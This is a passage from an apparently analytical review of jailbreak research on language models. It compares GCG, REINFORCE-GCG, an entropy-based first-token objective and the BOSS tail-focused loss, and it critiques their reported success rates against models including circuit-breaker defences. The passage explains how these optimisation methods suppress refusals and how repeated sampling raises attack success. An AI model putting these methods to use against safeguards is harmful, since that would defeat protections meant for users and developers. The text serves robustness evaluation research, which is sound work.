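In the table, REINFORCE-GCG does better than GCG in all eight comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. Both attacks ran for the same number of steps, although each REINFORCE step takes more than four times as much computation. On every model, taking 50 samples from plain GCG's prompts succeeded far more often than taking one sample from REINFORCE-GCG's, with less than a quarter of the computation. The two kinds of success are different, because a patient attacker only needs a prompt that works once in 50 attempts, while Geisler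 and colleagues wanted prompts that work nearly every time.

Against circuit breakers, the 4 per cent success rate for REINFORCE-GCG is far below the 23 per cent that Geisler and colleagues measured with the standard opening, and further below their headline figure of 50 per cent. The gap may be due to half as many steps, a different judge and a different selection of requests. Taking 50 samples raised the rate only to 13 per cent.

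### A ranking that reverses

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample (attack success rates of 25 and 32 per cent) but less robust with 50 samples (73 and 65 per cent). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but very harmful responses, and conclude that single-sample tests can miss how a model behaves when many people use it.

The general point follows from the statistics of repeated samples, but this example is weak evidence for it. With 100 requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 6 points, assuming the results are independent, so neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) had themselves warned in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and noisy judging can make fair comparisons impossible. The explanation that Gemma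 has more rare failures also does not hold for every attack. The REINFORCE-GCG results support it, since the models tie at 37 per cent with one sample and Gemma is 16 points weaker with 50. With BEAST, however, Llama loses more from repeated sampling, so which model has more rare failures seems to depend on the prompts used.

To check whether the gains from sampling were errors by the judge, two people reviewed 400 responses that StrongREJECT had scored as successes. They confirmed 59 per cent of those from the greedy baseline and 54 per cent of those where only one of the sampled responses had counted as a success, the cases most likely to be false. The paper's corrected success rates do not fit these figures, because the rates for single samples are about 80 per cent of the original rates when they should be 59 per cent.

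Taking 50 samples still gives a much higher rate than taking one under a harsher correction. If only 54 per cent of the requests that count as broken after 50 samples really are, the rate for GCG on Gemma would be 39 per cent, against 15 per cent for one sample. This correction is probably too pessimistic, because many of these requests had several apparent successes, and a request is broken if even one of them is real.

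### Fewer refusals, but no more harm

To see why sampling does so well, Beyer and colleagues tracked the full distribution of scores during each attack. The scores form two or three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or off-topic answers roughly between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Some very harmful responses appear long before the search finishes.

For most attacks the clusters hardly changed. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found prompts better than the one they started from. On the two models without extra protection, much of AutoDAN's success comes from hand-written templates that already work at the first step. An attack that tries a response at every step can therefore look like a successful search when it is mostly repeated attempts.

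Where the search did help, it mainly removed refusals. Let $N$ be the event that the response is not a refusal and $H$ the event that it is harmful. Since a harmful response is never a refusal in this classification,

$$P(H \mid \tilde{x}) = P(N \mid \tilde{x})\,P(H \mid N, \tilde{x}).$$

During GCG attacks, the first factor rose, while the second stayed almost constant on every model except the deeply aligned Llama 2. This is expected, because the affirmative-response objective rewards only a compliant opening. The curves for REINFORCE-GCG looked very similar, even though its reward comes from a judge that evaluates the response.

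This surprised Beyer and colleagues, who first suspected a mismatch between judges, because the HarmBench judge guided the search and StrongREJECT scored the results. The pattern was much the same when they reran the attacks with StrongREJECT in both roles, and they do not settle on a cause.

The finding bears directly on the argument for the REINFORCE objective. Geisler and colleagues expected that rewarding a response's meaning would correct the harmless answers that often follow an affirmative opening. If it did, the second factor should rise more under REINFORCE-GCG than under GCG. REINFORCE-GCG has higher success rates than GCG in both studies, but in this study the gain seems to come mostly from suppressing refusals more effectively.

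Part of the pattern would arise even with a perfect reward. When 95 per cent of responses are refusals, eliminating them can multiply the chance of harm by up to 20. If half of the non-refusals are already harmful, making them all harmful can at most double it. A search that follows the steepest gain will therefore reduce refusals first. The reward should be more useful once refusals are rare, or on models that seldom refuse but give useless answers.

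A change in the mix of requests could also hide an improvement if the curves combine responses to all requests, as they appear to. For example, there might be 20 compliant answers early in the search, all to easy requests, of which 10 are harmful. Later, the easy requests might still draw 20 compliant answers, of which 14 are harmful, while harder requests draw another 20, of which 6 are harmful. The combined harmful share would still be one half (20 of 40), even though answers to the easy requests had become harmful more often. Separate curves for each request would show whether this happened.

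*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It studies a search that edits the wording of a request without using gradients. One comparison kept the search fixed and changed only the score that ranks the prompts. Scoring the harmfulness of the model's actual response worked better than scoring the probability of an affirmative opening. This supports scoring the response itself, but it does not settle whether the search learned to make compliant answers more harmful. A search that scores many responses and keeps the most harmful ones also benefits from repeated sampling, an advantage it would not get from scoring the probability of an opening.

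### Maximising the variety of the first token

If the search mostly works by removing refusals, a simpler objective might do the same job. Beyer and colleagues propose one that needs neither a target text nor a judge. It makes the model as uncertain as possible about the first token of its response. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of allowed first tokens, which leaves out control tokens such as the one that ends the text, and let

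$$p(v) = \frac{P(y_1 = v \mid \tilde{x})}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}} P(y_1 = u \mid \tilde{x})}$$

be the probability of token $v$ among them. The loss is the negative entropy of this distribution:

$$\ell_{\text{ent}}(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{A}} p(v) \log p(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With four allowed tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 in natural logarithms, and equal probabilities give 1.39. If the most likely token in the first distribution starts a refusal, moving to the second cuts its probability from 97 to 25 per cent.

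The objective assumes that some of the other openings lead to harm. This is reasonable for many requests, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Zhou and Wang also found that apparently safe requests often had an improbable first token after which the model gave a harmful answer at least half the time.

Variety can matter even if the average score stays the same. Suppose every response to one prompt scores 0.1, while a sixth of the responses to another score 0.6 and the rest score 0. Both averages are 0.1, but only the second prompt produces responses above the threshold of 0.5, and 50 samples will almost certainly include at least one.

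Beyer and colleagues used GCG to optimise either the affirmative loss or the entropy loss. Each table cell gives the success rates for the two objectives in that order, in per cent.

| Model | 5 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44 / 56 | 87 / 79 | 20 / 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 / 64 | 79 / 84 | 37 / 29 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7 / 3 | 11 / 7 | 2 / 1 |
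| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4 / 5 | 52 / 55 | 4 / 1 |

On Llama 3.1, the entropy objective does worse than the affirmative objective with one sample and better with 50. When each response is judged yes or no, this reversal can occur only across several requests. If it is real, the affirmative prompts work often on some requests and almost never on others, while the entropy prompts have a modest chance on more requests.

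But the 5-point lead is too small to establish that, since it is about one standard error, and on Gemma the affirmative objective leads by 8 points. The paper's other results for ordinary GCG, in the table of five attacks, also differ from these by up to 15 points at 50 samples. After 250 steps and with many samples, the two objectives seem roughly equal, except perhaps against circuit breakers.

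The advantage after five steps is more convincing, at least on Llama 3.1, where it is 18 points. Flattening one distribution is evidently easier than making a whole phrase likely. The responses also sound more natural. Harmful answers under the entropy objective begin much like the model's answers to harmless requests, whereas the affirmative objective tends to make the model recite the target. In one case the HarmBench target named the wrong subject, and the model repeated the mistake.

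### Why a higher temperature does not do the same

Raising the temperature also makes responses more varied, but it does so at every token. If a higher temperature gave each token a 1 per cent chance of making the text incoherent, only about 13 per cent of 200-token responses would stay coherent. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 Llama 3.1 responses to unaltered requests, the success rate peaked near a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it as the text became incoherent. The entropy objective instead changes the prompt so that the first token varies, and the model then continues at its normal temperature. Applying the objective to more than the first token did not help, and sometimes also made the text incoherent.

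With 50 samples, the unaltered requests succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent with the entropy objective. Even with 1,000 samples, they reached only 65 per cent. But the compute budgets were not equal, because the 250 steps used to reach 84 per cent, at 92 responses per step, took as much compute as 23,000 samples.

The five-step result is a fairer comparison with plain sampling. Five steps with the entropy objective and 50 samples took about as much compute as 510 responses and succeeded on 64 per cent of requests. Plain sampling with the same compute would succeed on roughly 60 per cent, interpolating between the rates for 50 and 1,000 samples, so the entropy objective's early advantage is small. Five steps with the affirmative objective gave 46 per cent, no better than 50 samples without any attack.

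### Where variety is not enough

The entropy loss contains no measure of harm, so it is not consistent. At its optimum, every allowed token is equally likely, including thousands that no sensible answer would begin with. On Gemma, the success rate with one sample fell from 11 per cent after five steps to 6 per cent after 250, while the rate with 50 samples rose from 56 to 79 per cent. A developer learns little from such prompts about how often an ordinary user would see harm.

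The entropy objective broke 7 requests against circuit breakers, and the affirmative objective broke 11. A gap of four requests is too small to prove a difference, but a plausible reason for one is that the defence acts on the model's internal representation of harmful text, however that text begins, so a new opening does not avoid it.

The attack succeeded against the deeply aligned Llama 2 on 55 per cent of requests. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the model's training covered only a particular kind of harmful opening. That may be true, but the affirmative objective succeeded on 52 per cent, so the weakness does not seem specific to unusual openings. The same prompts succeeded only 1 and 4 per cent of the time when sampled once, so a single sample can be very misleading.

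### A tail of requests instead of responses

Rare responses form the tail of a distribution, and conditional value at risk is a standard way to target a tail directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes its use in reinforcement learning, where it optimises the average over the worst $\alpha$ per cent of outcomes. For an attack, this would be the average score of the most harmful $\alpha$ per cent of responses. If $\alpha$ is 5, this average is 0.4 for prompt C from the discussion of mean and best of $n$, whose responses all score 0.4, and 1 for prompt D, which scores 1 in 5 per cent of cases. Estimating the average by simple sampling takes many samples, because all the responses outside the tail are discarded. The entropy objective avoids this problem but does not measure the tail directly.

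The "tail-focused" loss of Xiao and colleagues, in their September 2026 method BOSS, concerns something else. They look for one suffix that works on many requests. For a suffix $z$, let $\ell(x, z)$ be the affirmative loss on request $x$, and let $\mathcal{H}(z)$ be the half of the training requests with the highest losses. The tail-focused loss is

$$L_{\text{tail}}(z) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}(z)|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}(z)} \ell(x, z).$$

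The tail here consists of difficult requests and does not depend on the distribution of responses to any one request. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.0 on four requests, and another has losses of 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The first has a lower mean loss, 1.10 against 1.15, but the second has a much lower tail loss, 1.2 against 2.0.

BOSS uses this number only to choose among finished suffixes, first to decide which to develop further and then to pick the final one. The search that produces them still minimises the mean loss. Even when choosing, BOSS gives the tail loss less than half the weight of the mean loss, after a separate rule has excluded suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests.

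Xiao and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to the tail-focused loss, but no experiment isolates its effect. On Llama 2, using the combined criteria only for the first choice raised GCG's success rate from 43.7 to 55.0 per cent, using them only for the second raised it to 65.2, and using them for both raised it to 78.7. Each variant also includes the mean loss and the exclusion rule. Their results with a second source model are even harder to assess because, according to the caption, all the standard deviations are placeholders.

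The tail-focused loss also has the same main weakness as the affirmative objective. It can stay high when the model gives a harmful answer in words that differ from the target response, so the half of requests with the highest loss may include some on which the attack has already succeeded.
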